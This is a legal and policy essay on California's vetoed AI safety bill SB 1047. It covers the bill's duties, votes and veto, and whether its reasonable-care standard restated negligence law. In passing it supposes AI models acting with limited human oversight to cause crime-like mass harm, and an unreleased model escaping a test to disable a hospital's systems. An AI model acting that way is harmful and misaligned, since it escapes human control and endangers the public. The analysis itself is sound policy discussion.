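# Was SB 1047 ordinary negligence law or a new burden on AI developers?

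## What SB 1047 required and how negligence law works

Senate Bill 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models. Its full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, and its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

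Much of the argument over SB 1047 was about the phrase "reasonable care". The phrase comes from negligence law, under which someone who carelessly injures another person has to pay for the injury. Wiener and a number of legal scholars said that AI developers already owed the public this care and that the bill mostly spelled out what it involved. Opponents said the bill would create a new burden.

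### The enrolled bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final text both houses passed, applied to developers of "covered models". Until 2027 a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company could also come under the bill by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would reset the operation thresholds, while the dollar thresholds would stay in the statute. These thresholds were high for the time. In a statement in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, Wiener put the largest models then in existence at about 10^25 operations,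 a tenth of the threshold for training.

The bill aimed at catastrophes only. "Critical harm" meant any of these, where a covered model or a derivative of one caused or "materially enabled" it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
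- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, causes death, great bodily injury or loss of property, and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The words "materially enabled" extended the bill to harm that somebody else causes with a model's help, but the legislature did not define them. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. It also excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to do the damage.

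Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. Most of the scheme depended on this protocol. It had to specify protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It also had to describe the testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had done what it promised. The developer then had to follow the protocol, put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year and publish a redacted copy.

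Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer also had to record the tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

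Other duties ran for as long as the model stayed in use. From 2026 the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the state Attorney General. The developer also had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model). The bill also protected employees who reported dangers and required operators of large computing clusters to find out who their customers were.

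SB 1047 gave enforcement to the Attorney General, who could bring a civil action for any violation. The state could seek a civil penalty if a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty was capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those caps were $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it.

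SB 1047 gave injured members of the public no right to sue under it, but anyone with a good negligence claim would have kept that claim. The last part of the chapter made the new duties "cumulative" with duties under other law and preserved every existing remedy.

### From introduction to veto

The bill went from introduction to veto in just under eight months. The dates and tallies below come from BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a copy of the official action history. CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, opposed the bill, and its *Vote Record* (2024) has the same figures for the three floor votes.

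| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee approves it | 9–0 |
| 21 May | Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it with amendments | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
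| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

Legislators amended the text ten times, and some descriptions of "SB 1047" still in circulation fit only an early version. The version before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April lacked the general duty of reasonable care found in later versions. It required developers to determine, before training a model, whether they could rule out a "hazardous capability" and to certify the result under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows that by June a protocol providing "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk had replaced that procedure.

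The August amendments changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", narrowed what the state could do before any harm occurred, and replaced the criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones. They also removed the Frontier Model Division, but the enrolled bill still set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models with power to approve the regulations on thresholds and audits. *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a Tech Policy Press tracker entry, is therefore only half right to say that the amendments scrapped the proposed regulatory body.

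The reasons Newsom (2024) gave in *SB 1047 Veto Message* have little to do with the points above. He objected mainly to the bill's scope, because it covered models based on the cost and amount of their computing. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

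Newsom did not give liability as a reason for his veto, and his message did not mention negligence, lawsuits or the standard of care. He sounded like a supporter when he came closest to the subject, agreeing with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and writing that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He may have had other reasons he did not state, as opponents had pressed many on him, but the veto is poor evidence for either side on whether the bill's duty was new.

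### Negligence in California

California put its general rule of negligence into its Civil Code in 1872, as section 1714. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed it as existing law when it analysed SB 1047. In the committee's summary, people are responsible for an injury they cause another by "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person, except so far as the injured person brought it on themselves. Ordinary care means reasonable care. The section states the general rule in its first sentence, which courts have interpreted ever since. Under their decisions, the injured person must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

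Suppose that a bottle of olive oil breaks in the aisle of a grocery and a customer slips on it.

Duty is the legal obligation to be careful toward the person who got hurt. It is easy to establish here because the grocer invites customers in and controls the floor they walk on. It is harder to establish when the grocer's part in the injury is more remote, such as when a stranger attacks the customer in the car park. Courts sometimes hold that a business had no duty to prevent another person's crime, and the claim then fails however careless the business was.

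Breach means falling short of reasonable care. If a clerk saw oil from a broken bottle on the floor and left it there for an hour before a customer slipped on it, the grocer breached the duty of care. If the bottle broke ten seconds before the fall, the grocer probably did not breach it, since no reasonable grocer could have cleaned up the oil in time.

The carelessness must also have caused the injury. California courts ask whether it was a substantial factor in causing the harm. If a customer faints and lands in the oil, the carelessness did not cause the fall, because the customer would have fallen anyway.

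Last, the customer must have suffered damage, such as a broken wrist that leads to medical bills and lost wages. A customer who slips, grabs a shelf and walks away unhurt has no negligence claim, even if the clerk was just as careless. If the customer who broke a wrist was reading a phone at the time, the jury reduces the award by the customer's share of the fault. This is how California courts now apply the rule's exception for people who brought an injury on themselves.

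These four elements apply to a driver, a surgeon or a software company as well as to a grocer, and negligence law can cover an industry without a legislature naming it. Supporters of SB 1047 relied on this broad reach in their arguments.

### How much care is reasonable

Breach is often the hardest of the four to settle, and the best-known attempt to make it exact came from Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge with nobody aboard broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept an attendant aboard. He proposed comparing the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Under this test, omitting the precaution is negligent when B < P × L.

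Suppose that without routine floor checks, there is a 10 percent chance each year that a customer at the grocery falls badly, and that a bad fall costs the customer $100,000. Having a clerk check the floor every hour costs $6,000 a year and cuts the chance to 2 percent. The checks therefore prevent 0.08 × $100,000 = $8,000 a year in expected harm. That is more than they cost, so a reasonable grocer makes them. A non-slip floor would remove the remaining 2 percent risk for another $5,000 a year, but would prevent only $2,000 a year in expected harm. Under Hand's formula, the grocer is not negligent for keeping the old floor, even if somebody then falls.

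The formula is harder to apply to the kind of loss SB 1047 addressed. Suppose a $2 million safety test would eliminate the risk of a $500 million harm, the bill's threshold. If the risk is 1 in 100, the test is worth $5 million and reasonable care requires it. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, the test is worth $500,000 and reasonable care does not require it. The answer depends on the probability of the harm. An insurer could look up that probability for falls in grocery stores, but there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it for AI.

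California judges tell jurors to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation, rather than giving them an equation. Jurors may consider what others in the trade do, what the defendant knew and how bad the danger was. Hand's formula is best read as an account of what sensible people weigh when they answer that question. It also explains why reasonable care demands more as the danger grows or as precautions get cheaper.

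### Strict liability, and duties made by statute

Negligence law leaves some injured people without compensation. A customer who falls in the grocery store despite the hourly checks bears the loss, because the grocer took reasonable care. Under strict liability, the grocer would pay anyway. California holds a few kinds of defendants strictly liable: makers of products with manufacturing defects, people who carry on abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and owners of dogs that bite.

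With the numbers above, a grocer under strict liability would still pay for the hourly checks and decline the special floor, because he would be comparing the same costs with the same expected losses. But he, rather than the people injured, would bear the remaining $2,000 a year of risk. Under SB 1047, the state had to show that a developer had violated one of the bill's duties, and the duty for a model's safeguards was to take reasonable care. The bill therefore did not make developers pay for whatever went wrong with their models, although people sometimes read it that way.

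Legal duties also differ in where they come from. Judges make common law by deciding cases, and each decision guides later ones. This works mostly in hindsight, with a court deciding what reasonable care required after someone has been hurt and sued. A legislature can instead set a duty in advance for everyone and choose how to enforce it. Suppose a city passes an ordinance requiring every grocer to keep a log of floor inspections. An inspector may then fine a grocer who has clean floors but no log, even if nobody has fallen. The ordinance adds the duty to keep a log to the grocer's existing common-law duty to keep the floor reasonably safe.

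The two distinctions are independent. California imposes strict liability for dog bites by statute and for blasting through judge-made law. Negligence law is also judge-made, but it rests on a section of the Civil Code. SB 1047 would have put the duty of care in a statute, but that settles little because the Civil Code already states one in the broadest terms. It is harder to say what the bill would have added to that duty, and the two sides tended to answer different parts of that question.

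### Four questions in one dispute

Soon after the veto, Kohler and Klaus (2024) concluded in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that developers must already take reasonable care under the common law. They thought the bill clarified the steps needed to meet this standard more than it imposed a new one, though they granted that it would have broadened the state's authority. Both can be true, because whether the bill was new depends on at least four separate questions.

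Whether developers already had a duty to take reasonable care depends only on negligence law, not on SB 1047. A grocer clearly owes a duty to customers. A developer whose model helps a stranger attack a power grid is further removed from the victim, and is more like a grocer whose customer is harmed by a criminal in the car park. The bill's wording does not help much here. It refers to "the developer's duty to take reasonable care" as if readers would already know of the duty, without indicating where it came from.

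Two laws can both require reasonable care and still differ in the conduct they demand, as with the ordinance on inspection logs. Parts of SB 1047 explicitly required reasonable care, but the annual audit and the 72-hour deadline were fixed rules, which a developer could break while being careful in every other respect. The Senate Judiciary Committee raised a different problem with the spring version. It called reasonableness "a common standard in tort law" but noted that it appeared in so many of the bill's definitions that developers might struggle to tell what they had to do.

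The common law and the bill differed on who could enforce the duty and when. A negligence claim belongs to the injured person and does not exist until the injury occurs. As Kohler and Klaus describe it, without the bill developers make private judgment calls with later liability in mind. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sued a developer that refused to test an advanced model, which in the grocery example would be like suing over the oil on the floor before anyone had slipped.

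The most practical of the four questions is how the risk of being sued would change. A company's legal duty can stay the same while its odds of losing a case change greatly, depending on what evidence a victim can get and what a jury hears about the proper standard. The April version of the bill told the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions for suits by people injured by a covered model's hazardous capabilities. The legislature had dropped that task by August, but the enrolled bill would still have made public a redacted protocol and a redacted audit report for every covered model, which a plaintiff's lawyer could read.

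## The case that developers already owed reasonable care

Wiener made his case most bluntly in a letter on 1 July 2024 to two of the bill's most vocal opponents, the startup funder and coach Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Both had warned startup founders about the liability SB 1047 would create. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) replied that the liability already existed. If a model causes or contributes to harm, he wrote, any harmed party can sue the developer, however small, under tort law (the law of compensation for injuries, which includes negligence) in most if not all states. He called the liability under the bill clearer and "profoundly smaller and more narrow".

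He was making three claims, that the duty to take care was not new, that the bill's liability was narrower than tort liability, and that the bill made existing law clearer. Supporters usually treated these as one claim, but they need different evidence, and the claim that the bill made the law clearer is somewhat hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing was new.

### A duty that everyone already had

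Wiener had given the legal basis six weeks earlier, when the bill's online critics included developers of open-source models (models whose weights anyone can download). In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), he wrote that the California Civil Code already required AI developers, like everyone else, to take reasonable care not to cause death, physical harm or property damage. He added that people harmed by a model of any size could already sue and, if they proved their case, recover damages. He was answering critics who seemed to believe that nobody could yet sue a developer.

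Wiener was more careful in May than in July. In the May letter he called the Civil Code's standard "extremely broad and vague", described the law on AI developers as new and unsettled, and acknowledged that a court might or might not find a given developer liable. Those caveats matter because the ability to file a lawsuit proves little. The customer attacked in the grocer's car park can file one too. Wiener needed courts to recognise that AI developers owe a duty, but he cited only the general rule and no decision applying it to an AI developer.

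The same gap shows in an interview Wiener gave Kelsey Piper of Vox in July. Some critics had said the bill was like making engine makers liable for car accidents. Wiener told Piper that engine makers are liable if the engine's design contributed to the crash and the victim proves negligence. But in that case the engine is flawed. SB 1047 also dealt with misuse, where a model may do exactly what a terrorist asks, and the closer comparison there is an engine that runs perfectly in a getaway car. Wiener also understated engine makers' liability, since the maker of a defective product may have to pay even if no one proves negligence. He knew this, because earlier in the interview he had said that strict liability was the rule for most products and that he had rejected it for the bill.

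Law professors gave the claim more authority by endorsing it, but they added little argument. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, addressed to Newsom, states flatly that "AI developers have a duty to take reasonable care under existing tort law". Most of the signatories were computer scientists, but five signed as professors of law: Lawrence Lessig of Harvard, Yonathan Arbel of Alabama, David Rubenstein of Washburn, Peter Salib of Houston and Matthew Tokson of Utah. The signatories cited no cases and took the duty for granted. They added that companies are normally held responsible for serious harm when they behave negligently.

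Lessig (2024) argued the point at more length under his own name in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*. He asked which American industry, unless a legislature has exempted it, may release a product that creates unreasonable risks of catastrophe without facing regulation or liability. He saw no good reason to exempt software developers from a duty that everyone else bears. Open-source developers commonly use licences that disclaim liability for what their software does. Lessig wrote that such a licence may make sense for ordinary economic losses but does not bind tort law. This is because people who lose power in a cyberattack, one of the bill's own scenarios, never agreed to the licence on the model that the attacker used.

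Lessig described tort law as "independent of, but codified in important ways by," the bill. The drafting history partly supports his view. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin explained the late amendments on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He described "reasonable care" as the most common standard in existing tort liability. He also discussed causation, using the example of a criminal who alters a safe model to make it dangerous but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. Ordinary tort law would not treat the original developer as a cause of the harm, and Calvin wrote that the sponsors did not intend to override that rule.

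But those amendments came in August. When Wiener wrote to Y Combinator and a16z, the bill still required "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, a phrase with much less history in the courts. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary broadly friendly to the bill, acknowledges that "reasonable assurance" probably required more care than "reasonable care". The claim that the duty was not new was therefore easier to defend after the amendments than when Wiener first made it.

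### Narrower than tort law

Wiener's July comparison between existing law and the bill comes to this:

| | Existing tort law | SB 1047, as Wiener described it |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Any harmed party | Only the Attorney General |
| Which developers | All of them | Those whose model cost more than $100 million to train |
| What harm | Harm of any scale | A catastrophe |
| What the developer did wrong | Failed to take reasonable care | Failed to evaluate the model's safety or to mitigate catastrophic risk |

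The academics who wrote to Newsom also said that a developer would owe no damages under the bill if someone could have done the same harm with a search engine, a weaker model or public information.

In the May letter, Wiener also listed three proposals from "major voices in the AI space" that he had personally rejected: automatic liability for any damage a model caused, a state licence before release, and a right for any member of the public to sue. The third proposal concerned only suits under the new statute, so rejecting it was consistent with his reminder that anybody could sue developers for negligence. In August the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell joined Lessig in writing to the state's leaders, and they too cited what the bill left out as proof that it was moderate. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Letter to CA state leadership from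 Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that the bill did not even hold companies strictly liable if a catastrophe occurred.

The comparison is mostly fair, although Wiener's own May letter had described the Attorney General acting on an imminent threat, before any catastrophe. But it doesn't address whether the bill would add to large developers' existing liability, which was their question. A covered developer would have faced the bill's duties in addition to tort law. Suppose a city authorises an inspector to fine its five largest grocers for dangerous floors. The inspector's power is far narrower than the public's right to sue, but those grocers can now be fined as well as sued.

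Wiener's argument works best for startups that spent less than SB 1047's thresholds, because they had no duties as developers of covered models. He was replying to startup investors and set out to rebut the claim that the bill "creates new liability for startups". For Google or OpenAI, the same argument shows only that the additional liability had limits.

### What the word "clarifies" concedes

By August the sponsors' website, a supporters' guide to the bill and several commentators were describing SB 1047 as a clarification of existing law. The guide, *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, says that developers are already liable in tort for failing to take reasonable care, and that the bill "provides more clarity". The Brookings commentary applies this argument to open-source models. It grants that the bill would discourage the open release of a dangerous model if a jury would find the release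 careless. A jury might well do so, since at the time a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. But the commentary argues that this effect counts against the bill only to the extent that tort law does not already discourage the same release.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who has also written on how tort doctrine applies to AI, thought that on liability SB 1047 mostly clarified what was probably true already but not yet widely known. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, reported this view in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* after the two spoke by telephone in August. Ramakrishnan seems to have meant that the bill would tell developers about a rule that already bound them, without changing the law.

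Clarifying the law can also mean settling a question it has left open, and Wiener's May letter fits this meaning better. He expected courts to spend the coming years working out how far a developer's responsibilities went, and he offered the bill as a more specific account of what reasonable care requires. Settling an open question by statute changes the law for whoever would have won in court. Without SB 1047, a developer that skipped a safety test could have argued that reasonable care did not require it, but the bill would have removed that defense against the Attorney General.

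How much the bill clarified is also open to doubt. The academics praised it for relying on reasonable care and evolving standards instead of prescribing a particular way to evaluate models. Wiener likewise wanted to avoid detailed requirements that would soon go out of date. In the podcast interview *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), he acknowledged that a bill has to balance prescription against flexibility and that people will criticise it either way. The supporters' guide shows the drawback of flexibility. It defines an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which would not have helped a developer decide whether its model was safe enough to release. The bill was clearest about the duties to write a protocol, hire an auditor and report incidents within 72 hours, none of which had a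 counterpart in the Civil Code's general rule.

Some supporters said that these parts were new. According to Lessig, the companies objected because outside audits and whistleblower protections would hold them to the safety protocols they already claimed to follow. The sponsors' question-and-answer page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, describes the bill as clarifying that developers of the largest models must take basic precautions. It also says that developers of derivative models would have "no new duties" and that only the original developers of foundation models would have new ones.

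Supporters also described existing law very differently when arguing that a bill was needed. Bengio, Lessig and their co-signatories complained that there were fewer regulations on potentially catastrophic AI systems than on sandwich shops. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024) quotes Wiener as saying on the day of the veto that AI companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Taken literally, that contradicts his claim that tort law already bound them. A charitable reading is that he meant regulation like that of a sandwich shop, which has to pass health inspections as well as compensate customers it makes ill. This reading makes the supporters consistent, but it also means that they wanted the bill to add a kind of control that AI developers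 did not yet face.

### Why clarification seemed worth a statute

In February 2024 an interviewer asked Wiener why the state needed to regulate companies that were already restricting their models for fear of legal liability. He answered, in Semafor's *California leads in US efforts to rein in AI*, that some laboratories took safety less seriously than others and that "you need to have a standard". Over the following months, supporters gave several reasons why a general duty in the Civil Code was not a sufficient standard.

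Ramakrishnan's argument was about deterrence. Tort law cannot deter people, he told Marcus, "if they don't know the law exists and applies to them". In the earlier example, reasonable care requires a $2 million test because it prevents $5 million in expected harm. If the developer thinks there is only a one in four chance that a court would make it pay, it expects to lose $1.25 million by skipping the test, and it will skip it if it considers only its own costs. If it becomes certain that it would have to pay, it runs the test. In Ramakrishnan's view, the legal duty is the same in both cases, but clarifying it has still prevented a possible disaster. A developer might resist a bill that only clarified its duty, because in this example the clarification quadruples its expected liability for skipping the test.

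Another reason was that, for the harms in SB 1047, the first court decision to clarify the duty might come only after mass casualties. At a town hall described in Transformer's *Wiener*, Kagan, a defender of the bill, said that the attacks it addressed were already illegal, but that this would not stop a terrorist organisation and a prosecution afterwards would come too late. The academics raised the same concern with critics who wanted to regulate only the applications built on models, asking what the "application" is when a criminal uses a model directly to do massive damage.

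Supporters also worried about competition. The largest developers had promised the White House, and later a summit in Seoul, that they would test their models for severe risks. Wiener warned in his July letter that such promises may shift as companies change leaders and face new rivals. The academics added that a developer taking precautions is at a disadvantage against one that cuts corners. They argued that liability would correct this without discouraging worthwhile releases, because it would stop a developer from releasing a model only if the developer itself thought the risk of catastrophe too high. That argument goes too far, since a developer may also hold back because it fears that a jury will wrongly call its care unreasonable, or because defending a lawsuit is expensive even for the side that wins.

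None of these reasons requires the duty to be new, but some supporters wanted more than a restatement of negligence law. The Nation (2024) reported in mid-August that Wiener was reluctant to accept a proposal by the AI company Anthropic to shift away from enforcement before harm. Marcus was dismayed when the final amendments weakened that part of the bill. He thought the state could now use the bill only after something terrible had happened, and he feared that companies worth billions would make "mincemeat" of the reasonable care standard. He still wanted Newsom to sign it, partly because it gave developers notice that the quality of their safety protocols and internal investigations would count in judging their care. But Marcus thought the bill's main weakness was that it required little more than tort law did, which was what had reassured Brookings.

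### Gabriel Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who writes about AI liability, supported SB 1047 but thought it required too little of developers. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024), written in May, describes the spring version of the bill as "a new regulatory framework" with reasonable rules. Weil objected that developers would be liable only if they broke those rules. He wanted them to pay for the harm their frontier models caused even if they had followed the rules.

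Nobody knows how to make such models reliably safe. In the grocery example, negligence and strict liability led to the same precautions because everyone knew what floor checks cost and how many falls they prevented. But a court can fault a developer only for omitting a precaution that somebody can name. If nobody had thought of a better safety method at the time, Weil wrote, it would be extraordinarily hard for the Attorney General to prove that the developer's plan was inadequate. A developer liable only for negligence therefore has little reason to look for methods beyond current practice. Under strict liability, a developer pays for all the harm it causes, so it gains from any method that reduces that harm, including methods no court or regulator has heard of.

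Weil thought existing doctrine could support strict liability. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, applies strict liability to an activity that is not in common usage and that creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Few companies train models with more than 10^26 operations, and Weil thought a model met the risk condition if it could plausibly do $500 million of damage and nobody knew how to make it safe. He granted that courts might hesitate to treat any software development as abnormally dangerous. If they did accept his argument, existing law would be stricter than SB 1047, and the bill would be even narrower by comparison than Wiener suggested.

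Weil considered the threat to innovation the best objection to his proposal. He replied that a developer whose models do more good than harm should still be able to profit after paying for the harm. This assumes that the developer receives most of the benefit. A laboratory whose model helps to cure a disease keeps only part of the benefit, but under strict liability it would have to pay for all of the harm, up to the limit of what it can pay. Strict liability could therefore stop developers from producing some worthwhile models.

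Weil worried more about the limit on what a developer can pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company can lose no more than it has, so its own expected loss is $10 million. It would refuse to spend $50 million on a precaution that removed the whole risk. Weil proposed making up the $90 million difference with punitive damages when the same danger causes a smaller accident. If there were a 1 in 20 chance of such an accident, the court would have to add $1.8 billion to the award to raise the company's expected loss by that amount.

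He also wanted the state to require more insurance for models with more hazardous capabilities, so that victims could recover more money and developers would have to satisfy an insurer before a risky release. He thought it was a mistake to base civil penalties on the cost of training, which may have little to do with how dangerous a model is. The enrolled bill included none of these changes.

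## The case that the bill created a new burden

Wiener had called Andreessen Horowitz's warnings about liability misleading, arguing that developers already faced more liability than the bill would add. The firm replied on 2 August 2024 in a letter signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The letter said that SB 1047 "does expand developer liability" and devoted a section to the point (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024).

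The firm was arguing against the July text, which still had the "reasonable assurance" standard, the perjury certification and the Frontier Model Division. The August amendments removed all three, but the firm's argument about civil liability hardly depended on them. SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics* quotes Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, dismissing the amendments as "window dressing".

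### What software developers were used to

The firm began by arguing that most software users have accepted terms that limit what the developer owes them. It then quoted *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2022), a California Supreme Court decision on the economic loss rule, under which negligence law usually does not compensate purely financial loss. A business that loses a week's sales because an AI tool fails will therefore probably have to rely on its contract, which probably gives it very little. The firm concluded that existing tort law put only limited liability on developers.

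This is a fair description of how software companies have operated, but it does not fit the harms in SB 1047 well. Deaths and injuries are not purely financial losses, and the victims would never have agreed to the contract, so Lessig's point about open-source licences applies here too. The firm's argument is stronger as a point about practice. Software developers had seldom paid for negligence, so a law that made them likely to pay would be a real change for them even if the duty was old.

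The firm also called the bill's duties complex and expensive. It objected that there were no standard measures of AI safety, so neither the developer nor the auditor would know what counted as passing. It described the civil penalties, and orders to shut down or delete a model, as "extraordinary remedies that establish liability well beyond existing tort law".

Suppose a developer breaks one of the bill's duties and the violation causes $1 million of property damage. If the developer was also negligent, it owes the owners $1 million. Under SB 1047, the state could have sought up to $10 million more for a model trained with $100 million of computing power, because the cap depended on the cost of training, not the size of the harm. The firm also worried that startups might suddenly lose access to someone else's model after building their products on it. It wrote as if the Attorney General could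 order a shutdown, when only a court could. Still, a company that loses an ordinary negligence suit normally pays damages and keeps its product on the market.

The firm also said that the technology industry had faced almost no regulation of development, and that rules normally took effect once a company offered a product to consumers. It added in a footnote that even strict product liability applies only to companies that sell or distribute a defective product. SB 1047 would have applied before the first training run, and to models that a developer never released.

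The footnote is right about product liability, but negligence law covers careless conduct whether or not anyone sells a product. If an unreleased model escaped from a test and disabled a hospital's computers, having no customers would not be a defense for the developer. The firm was right that the bill regulated development in a way that was new to software, but developers could already be liable for what they did before a sale.

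The firm also disputed Wiener's claim that the bill created no new liability for startups. It said that early-stage AI startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was the amount investors had put into such companies, not the cost of training one model. Its argument about fine-tuning was better, because the definition it quoted covered any model fine-tuned with more than a set number of operations, whatever the cost. The enrolled bill largely met that objection by setting a $10 million minimum on the cost of fine-tuning.

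### Answering for other people's crimes

In the same letter, Andreessen Horowitz said SB 1047 was unnecessary because building weapons of mass destruction and launching large cyberattacks were already crimes. The laws against these crimes punish the attacker. Many opponents thought responsibility should stay with the attacker and saw the bill as shifting some of it to the developer.

Y Combinator had taken this position in June, in a letter signed by about 140 startup founders. Geek News Central's *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024) reproduces the relevant passage, under the heading "Liability and regulation that is unusual in its burdens". Y Combinator wrote that developers cannot predict every use of their models, and that those who abuse the models should bear the responsibility. It also complained that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, a burden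 it said no other product's makers bore. The August amendments resolved that complaint, which was about the perjury certification, but not the broader objection about misuse.

Other opponents went further. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) told the Assembly on 6 August that developers would have to prevent harms "not directly resulting from the model itself". It thought they would be responsible even after someone else had removed all their built-in protections. Its letter was partly out of date, because it quoted the "hazardous capability" test that legislators had already dropped. The next day, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the U.S. House science committee, wrote to Wiener in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She said that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable when others misused it. She predicted that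 large companies would stop releasing the open models on which smaller ones depend as a result.

Wiener's reply to Lofgren, which Safe Secure AI (2024) published on the sponsors' website, did not directly address downstream misuse. He corrected her on the shutdown rule, which covered only models still in the developer's possession. Lofgren had also complained that the bill based liability on federal guidance that did not yet exist. Wiener replied that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had just issued a detailed draft, and that a legislature that waited for complete clarity would never act.

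At the Assembly Judiciary Committee's hearing on 2 July, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce testified that the bill would "upend traditional product liability law" (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2024, transcript). She compared it to making engine designers certify that nobody could ever build a dangerous car with their engine, and then holding them automatically liable if somebody did. The Chamber had argued in April that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm (CalChamber, 2024).

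Wiener replied that SB 1047 was not a strict liability law and did not require a guarantee. He was right on both points, since the July text defined "reasonable assurance" as something short of certainty. He then used Bennett's comparison to argue his own side. A person who flies a plane into a building is responsible for the crash, he said, but the law also requires the plane's manufacturer to follow safety procedures in designing it. He said that if somebody used a model to burn down a building, the victims could already sue both the arsonist and the developer. When Ash Kalra, the committee's chair, asked about open-source models, Wiener said their developers could be sued too, but added that they would contest the case and that the law was still developing.

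Opponents can draw a stronger argument than Bennett's from that last remark. If the law was still developing, courts might have decided that a developer owes no duty of care to people whom a stranger attacks with its model. SB 1047 would have imposed duties to guard against such attacks without waiting for the courts. In that case, covering misuse would have been the bill's biggest change.

### Paying for precautions and for harm

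The law can control a dangerous activity by allowing it and making people pay for the harm, as negligence law does. It can also follow the precautionary principle and require people to show that an activity is safe before they begin. In June 2024 ten signatories, most from free-market and technology policy groups, objected that SB 1047 did both. Their letter, which the International Center for Law & Economics signed and published, said this combination was incompatible with how people had developed open-source software for decades. Somebody who gives software away has no sales revenue to pay for safety tests and no control over what users do later.

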